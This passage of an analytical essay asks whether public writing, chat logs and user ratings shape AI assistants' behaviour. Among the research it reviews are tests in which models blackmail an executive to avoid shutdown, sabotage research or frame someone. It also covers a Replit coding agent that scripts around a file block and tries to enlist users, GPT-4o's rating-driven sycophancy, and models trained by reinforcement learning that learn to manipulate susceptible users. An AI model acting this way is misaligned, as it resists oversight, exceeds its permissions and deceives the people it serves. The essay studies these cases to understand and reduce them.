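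Wang and colleagues had found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on real people's wrong maths answers and insecure code. Fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned as long as it remained coherent. The question-and-answer format may matter, or models may learn more readily from text that another model wrote, but neither study can separate these explanations. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the artificial examples work by linking the role of assistant to a character the model has already learned. A nasty blog post may help define that character, but it doesn't link the character to the assistant.

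### From a concentrated dose to scattered posts

Except in the 4chan experiment, the researchers trained their models on a concentrated dose of text after pretraining. The brain-rot study used 1.2 million tokens of tweets, a quarter of what the ten-year blogger would write. Scattered through DeepSeek-V4's corpus, those tweets would make up about one part in 26 million.

Training on documents that concentrate on compassion can also change a model's values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents, or 5.1 million tokens, almost exactly the blogger's ten-year output. The model scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals, against 40% for a copy trained on compassionate questions and answers, and the researchers report that the compassion extended to people. The comparison favours the documents, because the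 second copy saw only about 0.19 million relevant tokens. The documents also presented compassion as something that helpful AI assistants naturally develop, which a post about a rescue dog would not do. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

Scattered text probably has less effect. If every example in a round of training is rude, the model can reduce its loss by becoming ruder everywhere. It can't do this with a mixed corpus, for the same reason that the insult in the router thread need not make it ruder in general. Wang and colleagues found that mixing matters even within fine-tuning. Misalignment appeared only when bad answers made up at least a quarter of the examples for health advice and three quarters for code, and training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of it.

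Fine-tuning examples are also usually written in the assistant's voice, whereas a web page records what someone else said.

### A test of everyday courtesy

None of these studies varies everyday courtesy or cruelty in the pretraining data and then measures how the finished assistant treats people. Li and colleagues come closest, but 4chan differs from C4 in subjects, slang and politics as well as rudeness. They also measured toxic language, which a model can avoid while still being impatient with a confused user.

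For the missing experiment, researchers could take a large collection of forum threads and rewrite the replies in courteous, curt and cruel versions, keeping the facts the same. They would train otherwise identical models on each version, give them the same post-training, and test them on subjects the threads never mentioned. If the model trained on courteous threads about car repair responded more patiently to someone filling in a tax form, that would be direct evidence for the version of the hypothesis that Gawdat and De Kai defend. Varying the share of rewritten threads would show whether the effect grows in proportion to that share or only beyond some threshold. We would need to know this before estimating one person's part in the effect.

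Cost is one obstacle. At the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues paid, three versions with three training runs each would cost about $315,000, and testing more shares would cost more. Vetter and colleagues say they could not afford to add or remove their documents during pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses small artificial tasks, also because of cost. In that experiment, the share of misaligned examples in pretraining had little effect on how far the effects of bad fine-tuning spread from an easy task, but it did affect how far they spread from a hard one.

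Rewriting the threads with a model would introduce a problem, because machine-written text had stronger effects than human text in Vetter and colleagues' experiments. The researchers would also need a comparison using unedited threads in which people were kind or cruel.

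## Checking what the developer's later training leaves in place

Even if courteous forum threads made a base model more patient, its developer would still train it further before anyone used it. Scott Alexander thinks this later training will settle most of what writers hope to influence. In Astral Codex Ten, he says he expects that a good argument for atheism would not make models trained on it more likely to be atheists, because religion is too sensitive for companies to leave to the corpus, so they will train their models to be neutral. Even without such a policy, he thinks the values a company trains into a model will also shift its religious opinions. For example, he says that training models to be helpful makes them lean towards Buddhism.

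Alexander then supposes that he is wrong, because developers change their methods or because the effects of training don't last. If a model takes a weighted average of all the opinions in its corpus, his essay has almost no weight against millennia of writing about God, and only people who publish 5,000 novels on the theme have any influence. If the model reasons through the question itself, a superintelligent one will get much further than his essay does. An essay can matter only to a model between these extremes, and he asks what theory of AI motivation would produce one.

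The dilemma is a stronger objection to arguments than to evidence, because even a model that reasons well can't deduce what someone's childhood was like or which of two repairs lasted ten years. But the dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to pass on a common value such as patience, which many people already advocate.

### How companies choose an assistant's character

Developers usually write down how they want the assistant to behave. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec for its models. Claude's constitution covers how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals, and leaves some ambiguous situations to Claude's judgement. The Model Spec includes rules for handling conflicting instructions, as well as default behaviour for when nobody has given any instructions.

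These documents affect a model only if the developer trains on them or on something derived from them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. The company trains Claude on example answers that follow the constitution. It also uses preference training, in which a separate model learns from comparisons between answers and then scores Claude's new answers. Users' ratings are one possible source of these comparisons.

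Anthropic also trains on synthetic documents about the constitution. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafts documents of each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrites them. Anthropic's instructions call for some neutral or critical documents and ban common names such as Chen and Smith. Anthropic also instructs the rewriter to imagine a model that already follows the constitution perfectly and consider what it would have read in pretraining. Anthropic is therefore generating large amounts of the kind of writing that Gwern and Cowen hope to contribute themselves.

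Company staff write the constitution and the Model Spec, but both companies have experimented with public input. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a small model on the result. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries, found that respondents mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and changed some of the passages they disagreed with.

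Each participant supplied about a thousandth of the answers, a far larger share than the ten-year blogger could contribute to a modern training corpus. The companies still decided what to ask and which answers to act on.

Some people have influence simply because they know the right person. Alexander once argued with a man who had strong connections at major AI companies and planned to train models on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics. The man offered to add any books Alexander recommended, but Alexander couldn't think of any he could recommend without reservations.

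### The blackmail tests

The best-documented case of a developer's training falling short comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. A model called Alex managed the email of an invented company and had instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson would shut it down at 5 p.m. and replace it with a model that had opposite goals, and that he was having an affair. The researchers made honest solutions look hopeless. For instance, colleagues had failed to change Johnson's mind, and nobody could reach the rest of the board in time.

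Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. These models presumably trained on much of the same web text, so the wide range suggests that developers' later choices mattered a great deal. Some models may also have blackmailed less because they were less able to infer that the affair gave them leverage.

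Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded it while training the model to be helpful and harmless. Training on other tasks might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might not have covered situations like this, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers think the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chats, but in the test the model had an email account and could act without anyone's approval. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training chats and varied the opening instructions, the model improved faster on the tests, even though the tools weren't useful in those chats.

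They also ran reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model's practice attempts are scored, on several versions of a smaller Claude model. All the versions kept improving, which the researchers take as evidence that post-training had not caused the problem. However, they deliberately chose the exercises most likely to reduce misbehaviour, so the result is weak evidence about training on other tasks, such as coding, which could still have contributed.

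The AI's name also affected the results. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another, randomly chosen name, though it still did so quite often. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and that an unfamiliar name separates it from the character Anthropic trained. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think".

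### Giving the model reasons

If the behaviour came from pretraining, training on different text should change it. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution. The stories were clearly fictional and did not focus on blackmail. After some ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories. In a separate experiment, training on a much larger set of constitution documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

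One set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, is especially relevant to the parenting version of the hypothesis. The characters set healthy boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and many of the stories were about ordinary exchanges with users. Adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. This is some evidence that examples of everyday composure can change behaviour in a very different situation. But the stories also narrated the character's thoughts and feelings, which a polite forum reply rarely does. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

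They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chat transcripts. The table gives the model's average rate of misconduct across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
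| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Plain demonstrations had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples with ethical reasoning worked much better. The advice transcripts were the most efficient, although the user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises. In one random example, a power-grid engineer wants to let automatic defences act with less human approval. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

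The advice data is smaller than the ten-year blogger's 4.9 million tokens, so one person can write enough text to change a model's behaviour, if it is the right kind of text and the developer chooses it for this stage of training. The demonstrations also suggest that a good deed without an explanation may teach a model poorly.

Training a model on near-copies of a test can leave it misbehaving in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate close to zero partly through such training, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests, though Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result covers only the situations they thought to test.

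### Disputing the science-fiction explanation

Anthropic said on X that it believed the blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Leistner's Euronews report, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, described the cause more narrowly as fictional stories about AI.

Kutasov and colleagues added favourable text and found that behaviour improved. This shows that such text can help, but not where the original behaviour came from. They didn't test either version by removing text about evil AI and retraining the model. Tice and colleagues came closer to that test by removing most writing about AI, both friendly and hostile. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but the reduction was smaller after post-training than before it.

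*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical LessWrong post, uses "hyperstition" to mean self-fulfilling misalignment. In the comments, its author offers two other explanations that fit the data. The model may have learned from stories about human blackmailers and played a disgruntled employee, especially since the scenario supplied every clue needed for a blackmail plot. Or post-training may have given it a weak drive for power, and blackmail was the obvious way to get it. In either case, a concentrated set of positive stories could have overwhelmed the original cause.

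A commenter defends Anthropic by arguing that the best fix for the behaviour need not match its cause. The story experiments show that changing what a base model predicts can affect the finished assistant, so pretraining is a plausible source of the behaviour, even though advice transcripts could fix it better than more stories would. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the experiments were irrelevant, but it supports only the general claim that the behaviour came from pretraining, not the specific claim that it came from writing about evil AI.

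If the model was imitating human blackmailers, the public's writing would still have influenced it, but novelists who write about robots would have no special responsibility. The name Alex suits a human employee at least as well as a machine, so the original scenario can't show whether the model was imitating humans or fictional AIs. A better test would train two otherwise identical models, one without stories about human blackmail and the other without stories about treacherous AIs.

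Critics also object to blaming the public. In the Futurism article *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, Vermes asks why Anthropic doesn't take responsibility, since avoiding such problems is its job. The LessWrong post adds that most writers didn't know their stories would train AI systems. Anthropic's results strengthen this criticism, because the company greatly reduced the behaviour with text it produced itself, without asking the public to write differently.

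### The pull back towards pretraining

Some researchers think that pretraining continues to pull on a model even after successful post-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to springs of different stiffness connected end to end. A large dataset is like a stiff spring and a small one is like a loose spring, so further training disturbs what the model learned from the small one much more. Their formula is roughly

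size of dataset 1 × change in fit to dataset 1 ≈ size of dataset 2 × change in fit to dataset 2

Fit here means how closely the model's predictions match a dataset. If the pretraining corpus were 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, a little further training would damage the fit to the post-training data about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining corpus. But the derivation treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues list this assumption as the theory's main limitation.

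The researchers tested two predictions. One is that models resist moving away from pretraining. They fine-tuned three Llama models in three steps and saved a copy after each step. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though one gap was only 0.0002. Another possible explanation is that a later copy finds those answers easy because it has already been through the earlier copy's training.

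The other prediction is that a more thoroughly trained model rebounds faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their scores fell faster and levelled off lower. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest model in these comparisons had only 7 billion parameters.

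*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this theory. According to the paper, the examples most likely to set off a rebound are those whose target answers differ most from what the safety-trained model would predict.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a rival explanation in which the rebound need not be a return to pretraining. In the simplest version of their equations,

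rebound = −a × s₊ + (1 − a) × s₋

where a is the probability that the model gives a good answer. The other terms, s₊ and s₋, measure how narrowly the model concentrates on the same few words in its good and bad answers, from near 0 for varied wording to 1 for a single choice. A negative rebound pushes the model away from good behaviour, although the new training data pushes too and may outweigh it.

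If a model behaves well 90% of the time, with s₊ at 0.8 and s₋ at 0.3, its rebound is −0.69, towards bad behaviour. If its good answers were more varied, with s₊ at 0.2, the rebound would be only −0.15. A model that behaved badly 90% of the time, in equally repetitive language, would have a rebound of +0.69, towards good behaviour. Huang and colleagues found reversals in both directions in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of answers.

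They also found that a model relearns good behaviour faster than it first learned it, even after later training has made the behaviour less visible. If later training simply returned the model to its pretrained state, we wouldn't expect it to keep this advantage. So post-training can leave a trace that ordinary tests miss, whether it taught good behaviour or bad.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives another explanation for the fragility, tracing refusals of harmful requests to a small, concentrated structure near the model's output. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 random harmless examples can disturb that structure while harming the model's general usefulness much less. The researchers studied only two families of mid-sized open models, so large commercial models may be more robust.

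Which explanation is right matters for the public-example hypothesis. If Ji and colleagues are right, the public's writing has a lasting influence on the model that a developer can weaken but not easily remove. On the other two accounts, a model can lose its safety training without being drawn back to the public's writing. There is strong evidence that safety training is fragile, but weaker evidence that models return to what people wrote. None of these experiments shows a finished assistant drifting through ordinary use. Each rebound followed further training, which a company may do before release and which anyone can do to a model they have downloaded.

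### Where public writing can still matter

An invented example shows why gaps in later training are so important. Suppose public writing doubles the odds that a base model plays a sinister assistant, from 1:4 to 1:2. Where post-training covers a situation well, it might divide the odds by 10,000. The writing would then raise the rate of sinister answers from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 20,000, a change few users would notice. Where post-training barely covers the situation, it might only halve the odds, and the same writing would raise the rate from 11% to 20%.

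Unfamiliar situations are one place to look for the public's influence. A commenter on AI Futures Project's article suggests that chatbots that encourage users' delusions are imitating flatterers from literature, such as Iago. But a model in an unfamiliar situation could also rely on habits from post-training. AI Futures Project expects practice on coding and other tasks to make models put success above almost everything else. Its example is a coding agent on the software platform Replit that was told not to edit a certain file. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to talk users into helping. A model could behave this way without having read about rebellious robots.

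Influence that depends on a gap in the developer's training may not last long. Opus 4's blackmail in tests became public in 2025, and Anthropic had largely eliminated it in those tests by the time it released Opus 4.5 later that year. A writer can't know which gaps a future model's training will have, and a developer that finds one can fill it by training on a few million well-chosen tokens.

Public writing may have a more lasting influence on matters the developer leaves open. Waight and colleagues found that chatbots describe some governments more favourably in the local language, which could be an example if state media in the training data caused it. Companies are unlikely to have written a rule for every government in every language. In Baines and colleagues' trading-ship experiment, too, the text a model had trained on earlier mattered until a few clear examples settled the question.

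Alexander's point about Buddhism suggests that a developer's training leaves fewer matters open than its written rules imply, because the values it trains also affect opinions on subjects the rules never mention. An experiment like the one with rewritten forum threads could show how many matters remain open if researchers also asked the model about subjects outside those rules.

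## Working out what chats and ratings teach

Most people never publish their conversations with a chatbot, but the company that runs it has copies and may train on them. A chat can also go straight into post-training, the stage that most shapes how an assistant behaves. A chat might therefore seem a better place than a forum to set an example.

### Tay and today's chatbots

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within 24 hours, trolls had got it to post racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes Tay as using people's replies to refine its conversational model. But a bot can also produce a slur by repeating what someone has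 just typed, so we can't tell from Tay's tweets alone how much it had learned.

Today's chatbots don't normally learn this way, because their parameters stay fixed while people use them. If someone insults ChatGPT, a stranger who starts a conversation a second later gets a model unchanged by the insult. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, explains that companies train in periodic runs, separately from the running service, so one user's idea doesn't pass directly to the next.

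The wait can be much shorter than for a blog post, though. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and each involved new post-training. The technology allows a company to train every week or even every day.

Many chatbots also have a memory, which is easy to confuse with training. The app stores details from a user's earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input later. If someone tells ChatGPT that she is vegetarian, it may suggest vegetarian recipes to her a year later, but this memory doesn't affect other users' chats. Companies let users control memory and training separately. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has one setting for personalization and another for training. If a chatbot seems warmer after months of politeness, memory may be the reason. The user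 can check by asking the same question from a new account.

### Whose chats companies train on

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy didn't mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in Amazon's chatbot about using interactions to improve AI models. The conclusion covers Anthropic only because of a change the company announced in August 2025. Before that, it trained on a chat only if the user had agreed.

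Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2026. He concluded that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default, although his table lists DeepSeek's default as unclear. He also found that at OpenAI and xAI, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down once lets the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training.

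More recent terms suggest that this exception extends beyond those two companies. The table summarizes the August 2026 versions of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*.

| Chatbot | When the company may train on an individual's chats | What the company may use after a rating or other feedback |
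|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unless the user has opted out | The entire conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Gemini | While the Keep Activity setting is on | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with Keep Activity off |
| Claude | While the user allows it in the settings | The entire conversation, which Anthropic stores for up to five years |

Google's terms allow it to use this feedback to develop "machine-learning technologies", and Anthropic's allow it to train on rated conversations. Anthropic mentions no exception for people who have turned training off.

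Other companies have similar defaults. Microsoft trains on Copilot conversations unless the user opts out. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, has done the same with individual plans of its coding assistant, also called Copilot. Meta may train on messages people choose to share with its AI features, according to a note it added in March 2026 to *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that users of Meta's chatbot could not opt out.

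By default, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from business customers or from its API, which lets other companies build on its models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* describes the same default for Anthropic's commercial products, with an exception for chats that users rate. Future models are therefore unlikely to learn from an employee's politeness to an office chatbot unless the employer has agreed to share the data or the employee rates the chat.

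According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, opting out of training doesn't remove a person's chats from training that has already started or from models that are already finished. Anthropic can also still use conversations it flags for safety review to train the models it uses to detect misuse. In that case, a user's bad conduct helps teach a model to recognize such conduct, not to copy it.

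### Training on the answer rather than the question

A company can use chats as example text for post-training. Suppose a user writes "Please could you tell me how to reset my router?" and the assistant replies "Hold the button for ten seconds." In pretraining, the model would have to predict every token of this exchange, including "Please". When developers fine-tune a model on example chats, they commonly score only the assistant's words:

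loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | everything before it)

The sum covers only the n tokens of the assistant's reply. The user's message, including the word "please", is part of "everything before it", so it affects the model's predictions, but the model isn't trained to predict the message itself.

A user's courtesy could still have an indirect effect. If polite questions in the examples usually come with patient answers and rude ones with curt answers, the model can lower its loss by learning that connection. It would then treat polite people better than rude ones, rather than becoming more patient with everyone. A developer who didn't want this could pair rude questions with patient answers too.

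Developers can also add whole chats to pretraining or midtraining as ordinary documents. The model then learns to predict the user's side too, and so learns how people talk to chatbots. This may affect how it represents users more than how it represents good assistant behavior. The terms from OpenAI and Anthropic don't specify which words of a chat the companies train their models to predict.

The assistant's side of an example needn't come from the original chat either. OpenAI describes its first step of post-training as fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. At Google, human reviewers read a selection of chats, judge whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. If a reviewer rewrites the answer about the router, its facts and tone come from the reviewer, and the user contributes only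 the question. The user still has some influence, because questions help determine which subjects the model is trained on.

Microsoft announced its plans to train on consumer data in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*. Among other things, it expects its models to learn colloquial phrases and local references from Copilot conversations. This fits the mildest version of the public-example hypothesis, in which models learn what people know. Someone who explains Glasgow slang to a chatbot may be supplying something scarce on the open web.

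Christakis found no company that guarantees its models won't pass on an original idea from one user's chat to another user. He cites research from Stanford and Yale in which Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel. But copies and quotations of that book are all over the web, and the researchers could prompt the model with its opening words. An outsider rarely knows how a private chat began, and the chat may appear only once in the training data. Christakis notes that publicly documented cases of chatbots revealing identifiable private chats appear limited.

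He also asked the five chatbots about the risk. All of them said it was very low or negligible, but not zero. As he points out, a chatbot's description of its own training isn't reliable evidence, so these answers show what users are told more than what actually happens.

Companies also try to remove personal details. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Microsoft promised to remove names, addresses and sensitive personal data before training. If someone described their childhood to a chatbot because they hoped, like Tyler Cowen, to be remembered by future AIs, the company might delete the parts that identified them.

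### Ratings, tests and comparisons

Ratings enter training differently from example text. A developer can turn thumbs-up and thumbs-down data into a reward signal, for example by training a second model to predict which button users would press.

A rating records whether the user liked the assistant's answer, not how the user behaved. A thumbs-up for flattery therefore teaches the model to flatter, however considerate the user is, and a rude user still teaches it honesty by giving an honest correction a thumbs-up. This is very different from the parenting that Mo Gawdat and De Kai describe, in which children copy what they see. It is more like training a dog with biscuits, because the dog learns to repeat what was rewarded rather than to copy the trainer.

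Users can approve of an answer without rating it, as when a programmer accepts a coding assistant's suggestion. In The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub's chief product officer reports that training on data from Microsoft employees raised the rate at which programmers accepted suggestions. If he is right, everyday use changes later models in ways other users notice. But this is the company's own report of an internal test, and a higher acceptance rate could mean the code improved or only that it looked more convincing.

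Chats can also serve as tests. OpenAI, for example, used real ChatGPT conversations to check models for deception. A conversation used this way doesn't train the model, but it can reveal a fault that the developer then fixes. Chats that go badly are probably the most useful tests, so a user who gets into a long, confused argument with a chatbot may contribute more to the next version than one whose conversation goes smoothly.

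Finally, a chat can contribute to a statistic. Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing it with the old one. It looks at the proportion of thumbs-up ratings, which of two answers people prefer when they see both, and how people use each version. The results help OpenAI decide which version to release, so they can affect every user even if no words from the test chats enter any training data.

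### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that gave users' approval too much influence. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI added new instructions to the model's input that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

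OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift.

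A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the developer scores each answer as

reward = quality + w × approval

where w is the weight given to users' approval. An honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for approval, because it tells the user that her business plan has a serious flaw. A flattering answer scores 0.7 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

| Weight on approval, w | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
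|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 1.51 |

The honest answer wins as long as w is below 0.6. Above that, training makes the flattering answer more common, even though the developer still counts quality and nobody has asked for flattery. The developer can also cause this without changing w. If other changes halve the weight on quality, the honest answer's quality advantage shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15, and the flattering answer wins once w passes 0.3.

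Users could move the line in the other direction if more of them gave credit for unwelcome honesty. If the honest answer's approval rose from 0.4 to 0.6, flattery would win only when w passed 1.0. If approval is the share of ratings that are thumbs up, one rater in five would have to switch from thumbs down to thumbs up. One person switching among a million raters would raise the line from 0.6 to about 0.6000012.

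The GPT-4o episode is the clearest case we have of users' behaviour changing the manner of a widely used chatbot. It supports the collective version of the hypothesis better than any of the pretraining experiments, because it involved real users and a finished product. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison with the same update without the ratings. The other changes in the update included memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each may have contributed.

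The case is also awkward for anyone who hopes that AI will copy people's better conduct. ChatGPT learned to flatter users because they approved when it flattered them, not because they had flattered it. OpenAI undid the change within days, once it decided the result was unacceptable, which suggests that even the combined influence of millions of users lasts only as long as the developer allows.

The A/B test didn't catch the problem, because the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the results were positive. Afterwards, it promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, both of which reduce the weight of users' approval.

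In an earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them when that earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

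These users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward manipulation. But it does weaken the hope that a sensible majority's ratings will outweigh those of a minority who reward bad behaviour. If the model can distinguish the two groups, it can treat each according to its own ratings, so the majority's good example may protect the majority without helping the minority, who most need protection.

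### One user among a billion

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, up from the 700 million that King and colleagues cite for August 2025. If OpenAI took the same amount of data from each of them, one person would supply one part in 1.2 billion of the chat data. That is about 180 times smaller than the ten-year blogger's share of DeepSeek-V4's corpus.

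A company is unlikely to train on everything, so some users would contribute more than the average and others nothing. Suppose each user has ten conversations in a week and the developer picks a million of the resulting 12 billion at random. A given user would have about one chance in 1,200 of having a conversation picked. A picked conversation would be a millionth of the set, a larger share than the blogger's. The user's expected share is still one in 1.2 billion, because the small chance of being picked cancels out the larger share.

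In practice, developers probably don't choose conversations at random. A developer that wants better answers in Welsh has fewer conversations to choose from, so each one counts for more. Rated conversations may also be more useful than unrated ones because they come with a judgement. As with writing on the open web, people have the most influence where few others have contributed, and far less through something as common as polite small talk in English.

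The A/B test is the one place where a single rating might tip a decision, like the last dollar in Gawdat's story of the village well. Suppose each of two versions receives 10,000 ratings, about 80% of them thumbs up, and the company releases whichever version gets the higher percentage. Chance alone makes the gap between the two percentages vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.57 points. Changing one rating moves the gap by 0.01 points. If users like the two versions equally, the probability that one rating decides the outcome is roughly

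0.01 × 0.4 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

or one in 140. (The 0.4 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre.) If users really prefer one version by two points, the probability falls to about one in 73,000.

The one-in-140 chance applies only to someone who is in the test. With 20,000 raters among 1.2 billion users, a given user has a one in 60,000 chance of being included, so the combined probability is about one in 8 million. This is the most favourable case, because a real company considers more than one percentage before it releases a model and can repeat a test if the result is close.

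Still, the choice between two versions may matter even when their ratings are nearly level, because versions that users like equally well can differ in honesty. In the worked example, at a weight of 0.6, the two answers earn the same reward for different reasons. A rating has only a tiny chance of making a difference, but that difference would affect a great many people, which is a reason to rate carefully.

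### Saying please to a chatbot

Courtesy to a chatbot can affect a later model only if the company keeps the conversation and trains on it in a way that depends on the user's tone.

The usual way of training on example chats makes this difficult because it doesn't score the user's words, and ratings leave them out altogether. The most plausible remaining route is that a developer treats thanks as a sign that the answer worked. In "Thanks, that fixed it", the informative part is "that fixed it", which confirms that the router is running again, something a rating often doesn't do. Someone who thanks the chatbot after every answer, right or wrong, would make thanks a less useful signal.

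OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and the experiment by Williams and colleagues are evidence that users' ratings can change a model. Neither measures what happens when users speak more kindly, so neither settles whether courtesy can change a model too.

A direct test would take fairly little compute, because it needs only fine-tuning. Researchers could take several thousand chats and write a courteous and a curt version of each user message, leaving the assistant's answers unchanged. They would train one copy of a model on the courteous chats and another on the curt ones, then compare how patiently the two copies treat the same new users, some polite and some rude. If training scored only the assistant's words, the copies should differ very little.

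The researchers could then repeat the experiment with new answers written by an assistant to each version of the messages. If the assistant answered courteous people more patiently, the two copies of the model would train on different answers, and the difference might carry over to new users. Courtesy could affect a later model this way, although a developer could prevent it by rewriting the curt answers before training.

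## Judging how far an example spreads through other people

Unlike a polite message to a chatbot, a polite forum post has human readers. They may write differently after reading it, and their posts can enter the training data too.

### Counting the replies that one reply prompts

Suppose each courteous reply leads other people to write r courteous replies that they wouldn't otherwise have written, and each of those leads to r more. Counting the first reply, the total is

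1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. One reply becomes 1.25 at r = 0.2, two at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

Even a multiplier of ten would leave the ten-year blogger with little influence, raising their share of DeepSeek-V4's corpus from one part in 6.6 million to one in 660,000. A multiplier that large would also require a long chain of imitation. At r = 0.9, the original reply and the first two rounds of imitation add up to 2.7, and the total doesn't reach nine until the 21st round. If r halved with each round because people copied copies less faithfully, the total would level off at about 2.4.

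### How abuse spreads

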